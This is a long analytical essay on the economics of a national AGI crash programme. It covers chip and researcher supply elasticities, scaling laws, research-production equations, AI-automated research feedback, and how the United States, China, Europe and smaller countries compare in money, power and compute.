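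People know how to make chips, just as they know how to make synthetic rubber, so enough money and time will eventually produce more. But unlike with rubber, only a few companies, several of them abroad, have the knowledge, and even they need years to expand. Nobody knows how to make AGI, so a country could not put its spare factories and workers to making it even if they were perfectly adaptable.

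### How to find out the elasticities

To estimate these elasticities properly, economists would need to know what each customer paid for a chip, a memory stack or a turbine, how many it received, and when. List prices mislead when customers have to queue. The premium for early delivery would be more informative. S&P Global reports that turbine buyers pay one, but suppliers rarely publish it. For the supply of researchers, economists would need data on total pay, who moved into AI and from which fields, and whether later recruits were as good as earlier ones.

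Economists would also have to separate the effects of demand from those of supply. When chip makers improve their factories, prices fall while sales rise, so a naive calculation would give a negative supply elasticity. The AI boom provides a cleaner test for turbines and electricians, because the sudden demand did not come from changes in how companies build turbines or train apprentices. By 2030 it will be clear whether GE Vernova reached 30 GW of turbines a year and how much prices had to rise first.

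Even that would only measure how suppliers respond to private customers, who might cancel their plans. Turbine makers had too much capacity for much of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine, so they have reason to be careful about adding more. A government could remove that risk by promising to buy a fixed amount every year for a decade, and suppliers might then expand much faster than they have so far. Strazik has said that GE Vernova is not capping its output at 30 GW. A government considering a national project could easily start by asking him and his competitors what they would build under such a guarantee, and at what price.

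## How much progress more computing power and more researchers buy

After paying the higher prices for chips and researchers, a country would still have to turn them into better AI. Both have diminishing returns, and adding more of one may not help much without more of the other.

### What a larger training run buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers measure how far off its predictions are. Some of this error is unavoidable, because several words could plausibly come next and even a perfect model can't know which one the writer chose. The rest, the reducible error, falls smoothly as developers use more compute. This is the scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

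reducible error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Berg and Ho's largest run would use about 500 times as much compute as Grok 3's. If b is 0.05:

500^(−0.05) ≈ 0.73

Researchers at OpenAI measured an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020, though they did not separate the unavoidable error from the rest. With that exponent, the larger run would remove about 27 per cent of the reducible error. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, did separate the two, and its results imply an exponent of about 0.15, which would raise the reduction to about 61 per cent. Each doubling of compute would remove only about 3 per cent of the remaining reducible error with the lower exponent, or 10 per cent with the higher one.

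These percentages don't translate directly into abilities, because the error is an average over every token and a smaller model already predicts most tokens well. A lower average could mean slightly better guesses about punctuation, or it could mean correct proofs instead of wrong ones.

The value of fewer mistakes also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. If it makes 27 per cent fewer mistakes per step, it completes 48 per cent. On 1,000-step tasks, the same improvement raises its success rate fifteenfold, but only from 0.004 to 0.07 per cent, which is still too low to be useful.

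*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, and estimates that a model's score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 500 times the compute would add about 40 points, or nearly three years of progress at the index's recent pace. This seems a larger gain than a 27 per cent reduction in error, but it assumes the trend continues over a very large increase in compute, and there is little public data on training compute since 2024.

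### Where the compute now goes

These scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Chinchilla is still the basic law for that stage, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but developers now make much of their progress in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Scaling laws for this are largely unpublished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute while it is in use, for example by letting it reason for longer.

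OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Anson Ho estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that GPT-5 took about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4 and performed similarly. He also observes that AI improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. A country that put everything into one enormous pre-training run could therefore be spending on more pre-training compute when companies had already found better ways to improve AI.

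Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Berg and Ho's largest run would use every chip for 100 days. If a national project kept to OpenAI's proportions, a year's compute would allow a final run equal to only about 37 days on every chip, a little over a third of the size of Berg and Ho's. That would lower the model's score on the index by about 6.5 points, unless the experiments produced improvements worth more.

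### Why ten times the researchers don't make ten times the discoveries

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

discoveries per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, and A is the level of technology they have already reached. In AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given result needs half as much training compute. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers leads to 1.6 times as many discoveries, and multiplying it by ten leads to five times as many.

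The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. When φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains as technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research.

The long-run gain from a permanent increase in research depends on λ / (1 − φ), which they call the return to research. If progress is steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes experimental compute as well as people. They assume that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Ten times the effort would then eventually make algorithms ten times as efficient as they would otherwise be, a gain worth 15 points on the index,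 or about a year's progress.

Getting that lead also takes time. If λ and φ are both 0.5 and research effort would have tripled each year anyway, the project's algorithms would be 3.7 times as efficient as the baseline's after one year and six times as efficient after two. A three-year project would get most of the benefit, but a country that multiplied its research effort tenfold would get far less than ten times the rate of progress.

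New people can even slow a project down at first. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop working to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A group of 10 people has 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 100 has 4,950.

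Brooks was writing about projects already under way, not whole fields. A country could avoid some of the trouble by setting up many small, separate teams, but only if the problem has enough separate parts to give each team useful work. AI systems may have similar trouble working together. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and compute a developer puts on a problem, the more work is repeated or wasted.

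Jones's equation also has no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that, under this equation, an unlimited number of researchers would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of technology limits how much extra research can achieve in a given period. That version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill say it is also harder to estimate.

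### Whether researchers can replace chips

A tenfold increase in research effort needs more compute for experiments as well as more people. If a country can get only the people, the benefit depends on how well they can make up for the missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Its usual formula, with equal weight on compute (K) and researchers (L), is:

research effort = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

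Let both inputs start at 1, then multiply the researchers by ten and leave compute unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1:

(0.5 + 0.5/10)^(−1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5:

(0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 2.08² ≈ 4.3

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
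| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

With a return to research of 1, multiplying research effort by 1.8 would eventually put the country about three months ahead, and multiplying it by 4.3 would put it nearly eight months ahead. Both figures assume it could find ten times as many researchers. If ten times the payroll bought only 70 per cent more researchers, the most that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' estimates suggest, research effort would rise by 26 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and the lead would be about five weeks.

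When the number of researchers is very large, a small difference in the elasticity has a large effect on the pace of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that if ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. Thirty years of progress in one would still be extraordinary. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same researchers would only double the pace.

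### Two estimates of the elasticity that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research they want to do. If so, when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ per cent.

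Simply counting the compute available for research gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. Companies had shifted strongly towards compute as it became far cheaper relative to researchers, which suggests that chips can easily replace people.

They then repeated the calculation, measuring compute by the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. Between 2014 and 2024, the cost of a floating-point operation fell greatly, but the cost of a test at the largest scale rose greatly, and faster than wages.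 Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which would be expected if people could not replace such tests.

The second approach is closer to how developers describe their work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) found that the improvements that help large models most need the most compute to discover and test. But Whitfill and Wu had much worse data for the second approach. They didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

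Their ratio also looks doubtful beside OpenAI's 2024 figure of nine times as much compute for experiments and other unreleased work as for final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, yet progress has not stopped for lack of either, which is some indirect evidence against a very low elasticity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that large experiments are the scarce input, because the experiments have grown along with the supply of chips.

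Neither number is a sound basis for planning a national project. Investing in both researchers and computing power for experiments is safer, because a country that invested in only one might choose the wrong one.

### How fast methods improve

The return to research of 1 depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but estimates of that rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, taken from a 2024 study, which is near the low end. Ho and four colleagues compared individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and reported a median of about ten, but their results ranged from two to 400 and they called the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16 to 60. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy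 of AI Progress* is the lowest, at 1.6 with data and model size held fixed.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | Gundlach |
| Pre-training, standard estimate from 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Epoch AI |
| Mostly pre-training, statistical model | 6 times (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Mostly pre-training, comparison of individual models | 10 times (2 to 400) | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
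| All training, Ho's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | MIRI |

Part of the spread comes from sparse data. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency repeated every month, it would compound to a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year, which is absurd. Companies also keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top of most benchmarks too soon for anyone to measure a long trend.

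The estimates also measure different things. Matching an existing model's abilities is easier than surpassing them, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This method reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it doesn't produce a better model than the one copied. A country trying to be the first to build AGI should therefore expect much less than 60-fold gains a year.

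Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be due to better data. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate new text for particular skills and pay experts to write problems. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. If data accounts for much of the progress, a state could buy some of that progress without finding more AI researchers, for example by paying doctors, engineers and managers to record and check difficult work. Abilities for which feedback is slow might need such data most.

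Compute may account for another part. An earlier estimate put the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important inventions from that period at small scale and found that together they raised efficiency less than tenfold. Adding others from published research still gave a total of less than 100-fold.

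Much of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced, in a small run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the measured gain at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms, to this change of design. They had to extrapolate from tiny experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute, so the exact share is uncertain.

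Spending on compute and improving methods may be partly the same thing. If so, a country with far larger training runs would get more out of existing designs, even if its researchers discovered nothing. Dafoe uses "hardware overhang" for a stock of computing power that becomes much more useful after an algorithmic breakthrough, and a national stock of chips could be one. But the breakthrough would have to come soon, since chips lose much of their value within about four years. By the same reasoning, a country with many researchers and few chips might not make fast progress, however clever its people were.

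### Whether AI can supply the researchers

If AI could do research, a country could use chips in place of researchers. The number of AI researchers it could run would be its available compute divided by the compute each one needs, and better algorithms would increase that number.

The AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Suppose a project uses a tenth of its experimental compute to run AI researchers, which increases its research workforce 100-fold. If the elasticity is again 0.5, research effort rises to about 1.8 times its original level. If the project needs half of the compute to get the same workforce, research effort barely changes, because the loss of experiments offsets the gain in researchers. At an elasticity of 2, giving up half the compute would still multiply research effort by about 29.

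More efficient algorithms only partly solve this. They let researchers run more experiments of a given size, but they also make the largest models more powerful for the same compute, so developers who want to know what works at the frontier still have to test at that scale. In their second approach, Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms do not increase the number of frontier experiments a company can run.

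Companies say that AI already does a good deal of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

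Neither company's figures show how much faster research is moving. If AI took over 26 per cent of the working time and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research could move at most 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller, because someone has to check what it produces. Some evidence of a real change comes from outside the companies' own ratings. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

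Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help has become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of people and compute stopped growing. For that to happen, each improvement in algorithms has to lead, through more capable AI and the research it does, to a larger one. Their condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

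With a return of 1, each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual gain, they start with Anthropic staff who said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

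4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain is only about 4 per cent a point.

The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fourfold figure would then be enough for self-sustaining progress, though the twofold one would not. If methods improve only 1.6-fold, the threshold is around 40 per cent. Recent research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July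 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even feedback too weak to sustain itself would make a national effort more productive. On the twofold figure, each gain in algorithms, measured in orders of magnitude, leads to another about 0.28 times as large, and so on. Together they add up to 1/(1 − 0.28), or about 1.4, times the original gain. Extra research that would make algorithms ten times as efficient without feedback would eventually make them about 25 times as efficient with it, or nearly 200 times on the fourfold figure. This feedback may be the best reason to think that a large push would achieve more now than it would have a few years ago.

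### What could stop the acceleration

AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and even eliminating its compute use would only double overall efficiency. The acceleration would therefore be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in making existing software run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

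The finished models could have the same weakness. AI may need little beyond programming and mathematics to find more efficient algorithms, so even a runaway improvement in algorithms might not produce AI with the other abilities that a strict definition of AGI requires.

Progress also depends on how soon the research could continue without people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets each chip do more research from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. If every task is necessary, running a million more copies of an AI model may add little while people are still struggling to keep up with the tasks it can't do. The paper's model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so it can't show that replacing people would be enough.

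Models that assume full automation predict much faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback within research with a second loop, in which greater economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. This is compatible with the finding that feedback is currently too weak, because software research is far from fully automated. The disagreement is about how soon it could be fully automated, and whether the need for experiments would then slow progress.

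GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, also covers the whole chain from investment to output. Spending raises effective compute, effective compute determines how many kinds of work AI can do, and the extra output funds more spending. Because the model includes the costs of expanding too quickly, it suits a thought experiment about a crash programme better than a simple scaling law does. But its users have to assume how much effective compute AI needs to do all work, which is close to what the thought experiment is meant to find out. The model is most useful for seeing how the answer changes with that assumption.

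### An experiment that would help settle it

Companies could learn a lot about the elasticity of substitution by randomly giving some research teams more researchers, some more experimental compute, some both, and some neither. Cunningham and colleagues propose a version of this test, as do Ho and Whitfill. Both groups' own figures come from companies that chose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

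The changes would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling the researchers and leaving compute alone should raise a team's output by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide that gap. With ten times the researchers, output should rise to 1.8 or 4.3 times its original level, which would be much easier to tell apart. The small gap from doubling is also a problem for the cheapest alternative that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people or twice the compute. Few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish 33 per cent from 46.

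Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment would be expensive and would run into Brooks's law. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute: companies could give some teams ten or 100 times as much AI labour. The result would apply to AI researchers but not necessarily to human ones, and a country planning a project now needs to know about both.

The experimenters would also have to test the teams' ideas in very large models, because a team with little compute might produce many improvements that stop working in larger models. They could measure how much less compute a large model needed with these ideas to reach a fixed score, including on tasks the teams had not been able to practise on. Few organisations have enough chips for this, and those that do have little reason to share the results. A government considering spending hundreds of billions of dollars could first pay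 several companies to run the experiment, on condition that it saw the results.

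## How the answer differs between the United States, China and a smaller country

Most of the figures so far are for the United States. Another government would face the same scaling laws and the same few suppliers, but it would have less money or fewer researchers, or it might not be allowed to buy the best equipment.

### What it would cost to match the American companies

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. How hard it would be for a country to match them depends first on the size of its economy. The International Monetary Fund's October forecasts for the two largest economies are in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), and those for Japan, the United Kingdom and India are in 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). South Korea's is in Denar.mk's *Ранг-листа на економиите во светот*. The European Union accounts for about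 17 per cent of world GDP (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND Europe, 2025), or roughly $22 trillion.

| Economy | GDP in 2026 | Share needed to match the four companies ($725 billion) | Share needed to match Amazon alone ($220 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.64 trillion | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| European Union | About $22 trillion | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| China | $21.55 trillion | 3.4% | 1.0% |
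| Japan | $4.34 trillion | 17% | 5.1% |
| United Kingdom | $4.27 trillion | 17% | 5.2% |
| India | $4.06 trillion | 18% | 5.4% |
| South Korea | $2.25 trillion | 32% | 9.8% |
| A country the size of Malaysia | About $500 billion | 145% | 44% |

China could match the companies by spending a smaller share of its GDP than Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the American build-out. The United Kingdom would need about a third of its Second World War effort. A country with a $500 billion economy could not match them.

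The last column is a fairer test, because the American companies compete with each other and a national project would have to keep up only with the largest. By that measure, the United Kingdom, Japan and India could keep up while spending well below the level of a total war. The smallest country in the table would still need a war economy to match one American company.

These shares use market exchange rates, which suit imported chips but understate what China can buy at home, where builders and engineers cost less. A mobilising government can order electricians to a building site, but it has to pay NVIDIA in dollars. The United States can pay in its own currency, while other countries have to earn dollars through exports, borrow them, or buy them with their own currencies. If the United Kingdom tried to buy hundreds of billions of dollars in a year, the pound would fall and every chip would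 cost more in pounds. 财联社 reports that a weak yen has already cut Japan's purchasing power.

One advantage small buyers do have is that they barely affect market prices. If South Korea spent the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, about $9 billion a year, it could buy at close to today's prices. The same share in the United States is about $130 billion a year, enough to push prices up.

### Whose grid could carry it

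Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW). Actual consumption is lower than this figure, which Epoch calculated by multiplying the number of each type of chip sold by its maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

American power stations produce roughly 500 GW on average and Chinese ones more than twice that, while the United Kingdom uses about 35 GW. Running all the world's AI chips would take about 6 per cent of American output, less than 3 per cent of Chinese output, and more than four-fifths of British consumption. Electric Insights' *The Government’s AI plans will supercharge electricity demand* cites a forecast that AI's global power demand will exceed Britain's total demand by 2030. Epoch AI's estimate suggests this could happen sooner.

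Berg and Ho's largest training run would need about 18.5 GW, which the American or Chinese grid could supply with some disruption. Smaller countries would struggle to host it. Epoch AI puts peak demand at 19 GW in the Netherlands and 7 GW in New Zealand, so the Netherlands would have to build almost a second national power system for the run, and New Zealand the equivalent of more than two.

Large grids also have more spare capacity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that the American grid could free 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by just 0.25 per cent. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A small country could do the same, but it would free only a few gigawatts.

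### The machine China cannot buy

China has enough money and electricity for a national project, but not enough chips. Negele and colleagues cite reports that Huawei made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and that Chinese companies imported roughly a million American ones in 2024. Berg and Ho's pooled American project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Huawei would need 135 years to make that many chips at its 2025 rate, even if each were as good as an H100.

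China's main obstacle is extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Because of export controls, ASML has never sold an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a customer in China, so China has been trying to build its own. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype was part of a six-year government drive for self-sufficiency in chips, in which Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that together have thousands of engineers. The machine produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Much of the account rests on two anonymous sources.

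The project shows that a country can buy tacit skill, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully write down, by hiring people who have it. From 2019, China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Its recruits included ASML's former head of light-source technology, and some of them worked under false names. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

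This was cheap for a national effort. A thousand recruits at $700,000 each would cost $700 million, less than the price of three ASML machines. It may also have saved a lot of time. ASML took 18 years from its first working prototype in 2001 to the first commercially available chips in 2019, while China will have taken three to five years if it meets either date.

But some of the skill belongs to whole organisations, which China could not hire. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because researchers have struggled to get optics like those made by Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to produce. Chinese institutes are developing their own optics, and the team has salvaged parts from old ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera over each desk records the work. Even if one machine made working chips, a chip industry would need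 many reliable machines.

The most important fact for the thought experiment is that ASML had already succeeded. China knew that the machine was possible and roughly how it worked, and could recruit people who had built one. No country can recruit people who have built AGI, because nobody has built it. The lithography project is therefore better evidence of how quickly a determined country could build AGI after another country had done so than of how quickly it could build it first.

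### Why Chinese models are so close behind

Despite the shortage of chips, Chinese models perform nearly as well as American ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares them on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The report gives this lead as 2.7 per cent.

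The percentage has little meaning, because Arena's scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing how the models compare. The difference in points is more informative. With the usual formula for chess ratings, it implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer this often:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

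That is a small advantage, though Arena may understate it because people who judge a single answer may not notice which model could finish a week's research. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some companies' scores partly reflect adaptation to Arena. According to Negele and colleagues, industry analysts estimated in 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind.

The difference in spending looks enormous by comparison. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

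Private investment figures leave out a lot of spending. Stanford HAI estimates that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is nearly $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's total would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment to about 14. If the funds spent all of it within ten years, the ratio would be about nine. There is also state money for hardware, such as the $47.5 billion chip fund that GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* describes. The figures also can't include everything that established companies spend from their own revenue, because the four American giants invested $410 billion in 2025, more than the American total for private investment.

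Computing power is a better measure of what developers have to work with. Negele and colleagues give the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, China 14 per cent and the European Union nearly 5 per cent. These shares are rough, because they come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, ten times the compute is worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly one year of progress. If each region's largest models get the same share of its compute, the expected delays are:

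China: log₁₀(75/14) ≈ 0.73 years, or about 9 months

European Union: log₁₀(75/5) ≈ 1.18 years, or about 14 months

So even a large difference in resources should produce only a modest delay. If China had really been short of compute by a factor of 23, the same calculation would give a delay of 16 months. The analysts estimate three to six months for China and six to 12 for Europe. Their estimates are shorter than these calculated delays, which suggests that followers have some help.

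Copying is one likely source, since a developer can cheaply train its model on the answers of a better one. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much Chinese developers have gained from copying.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also help companies keep up, because a company that starts from a rival's open model doesn't have to repeat the rival's work. In March 2026 the best open model was GLM-5, a Chinese model with an Arena score of 1,454. Open models probably do more to explain why Chinese companies stay close to one another than why the best of them stays close to the Americans, since the leading American model was closed.

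Chinese companies have also found more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by having it write groups of answers and comparing them against fixed rules, so it didn't need labelled data or a second model to judge the answers. But DeepSeek published the method, and a more efficient method narrows the gap only while the leading country's developers don't know it. If every developer adopts an improvement that halves the compute a task needs, the country with five times the chips still has five times the effective compute.

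All of this makes it easier to follow, but a country trying to reach AGI first would have nobody to copy. China's best chance of leading soon may be to pool the chips it has. Berg and Ho estimated that merging all American compute would make the largest project four to five times bigger, which implies that the largest American developer controls 15 to 19 per cent of the world's AI compute. If China put its 14 per cent into one project, it would nearly match that developer. To do so, it would have to take chips from paying customers and make different kinds of chips work together, and it would lose the advantage if the United States pooled its own chips.

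China could also bring researchers home. Negele and colleagues write that it has about 47 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but that only 12 per cent of top talent worked in Chinese institutions in 2022. The larger figure presumably counts researchers by country of origin. The lithography project shows that the Chinese government knows how to recruit them. American employers may find it harder to compete than before, since MeriTalk reports that the United States has become less able to attract AI talent from abroad.

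### Europe has the money but not the project

The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, but it is far behind in AI. In 2024 it produced three notable models, compared with 15 from China and 40 from the United States, according to Negele and colleagues. They leave out London-based Google DeepMind because an American company owns it. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, had revenue of $30 million that year, while OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025.

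Several difficulties in Europe would slow even a well-funded project. In 2023 its industrial electricity cost 158 per cent more than America's. Permits for a new data centre take about 48 months on average. Employers have fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 advanced AI engineering vacancies, and the experts who stay are scattered across many small centres.

Europe's plans are also much smaller than its economy would allow. The European Commission wants up to five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027 or 2028. The planned total of about 500,000 chips is less than 2 per cent of the hardware in Berg and Ho's pooled project. The Commission hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, but Negele and colleagues count only about €7 billion of new public money. Even if spent in a single year, that would be about 0.04 per cent of the Union's GDP, a tenth of the Manhattan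 Project's share at its peak. Because Europe has not tried full commitment, its weak position is little evidence of what full commitment would achieve.

The EU would find it hard to organise a full commitment. Its governments can regulate AI by qualified majority, but they must agree unanimously on the tax and budget decisions a crash programme would need. Hungary once used its veto to hold up an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. An emergency could unite the governments, or a few could go ahead without the rest on a smaller budget.

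Europe's strongest leverage is ASML, whose lithography machines it could in principle offer in return for guaranteed supplies of AI chips. But ASML depends on American technology, including lasers from its American division, and Europe relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy. Negele and colleagues describe the result as a kind of mutual deterrence.

### How small is too small

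The scaling laws set no minimum size for a country. By the calculation above, a project with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would be only about two years behind. The calculation becomes unreliable for very small projects, though, because some requirements don't shrink with the economy. A team has to be large enough to cover every part of the work and has to test its ideas near the scale at which it will use them.

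The cost of the largest training runs is one such minimum, and it keeps rising. Negele and colleagues report that it has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Suppose a country will pay up to a tenth of its current GDP for one run:

| Economy | Most it would pay for one run | When the cost passes that limit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $50 billion | Mid-2031 |
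| United Kingdom | $427 billion | Late 2033 |
| United States | $3.3 trillion | Early 2036 |

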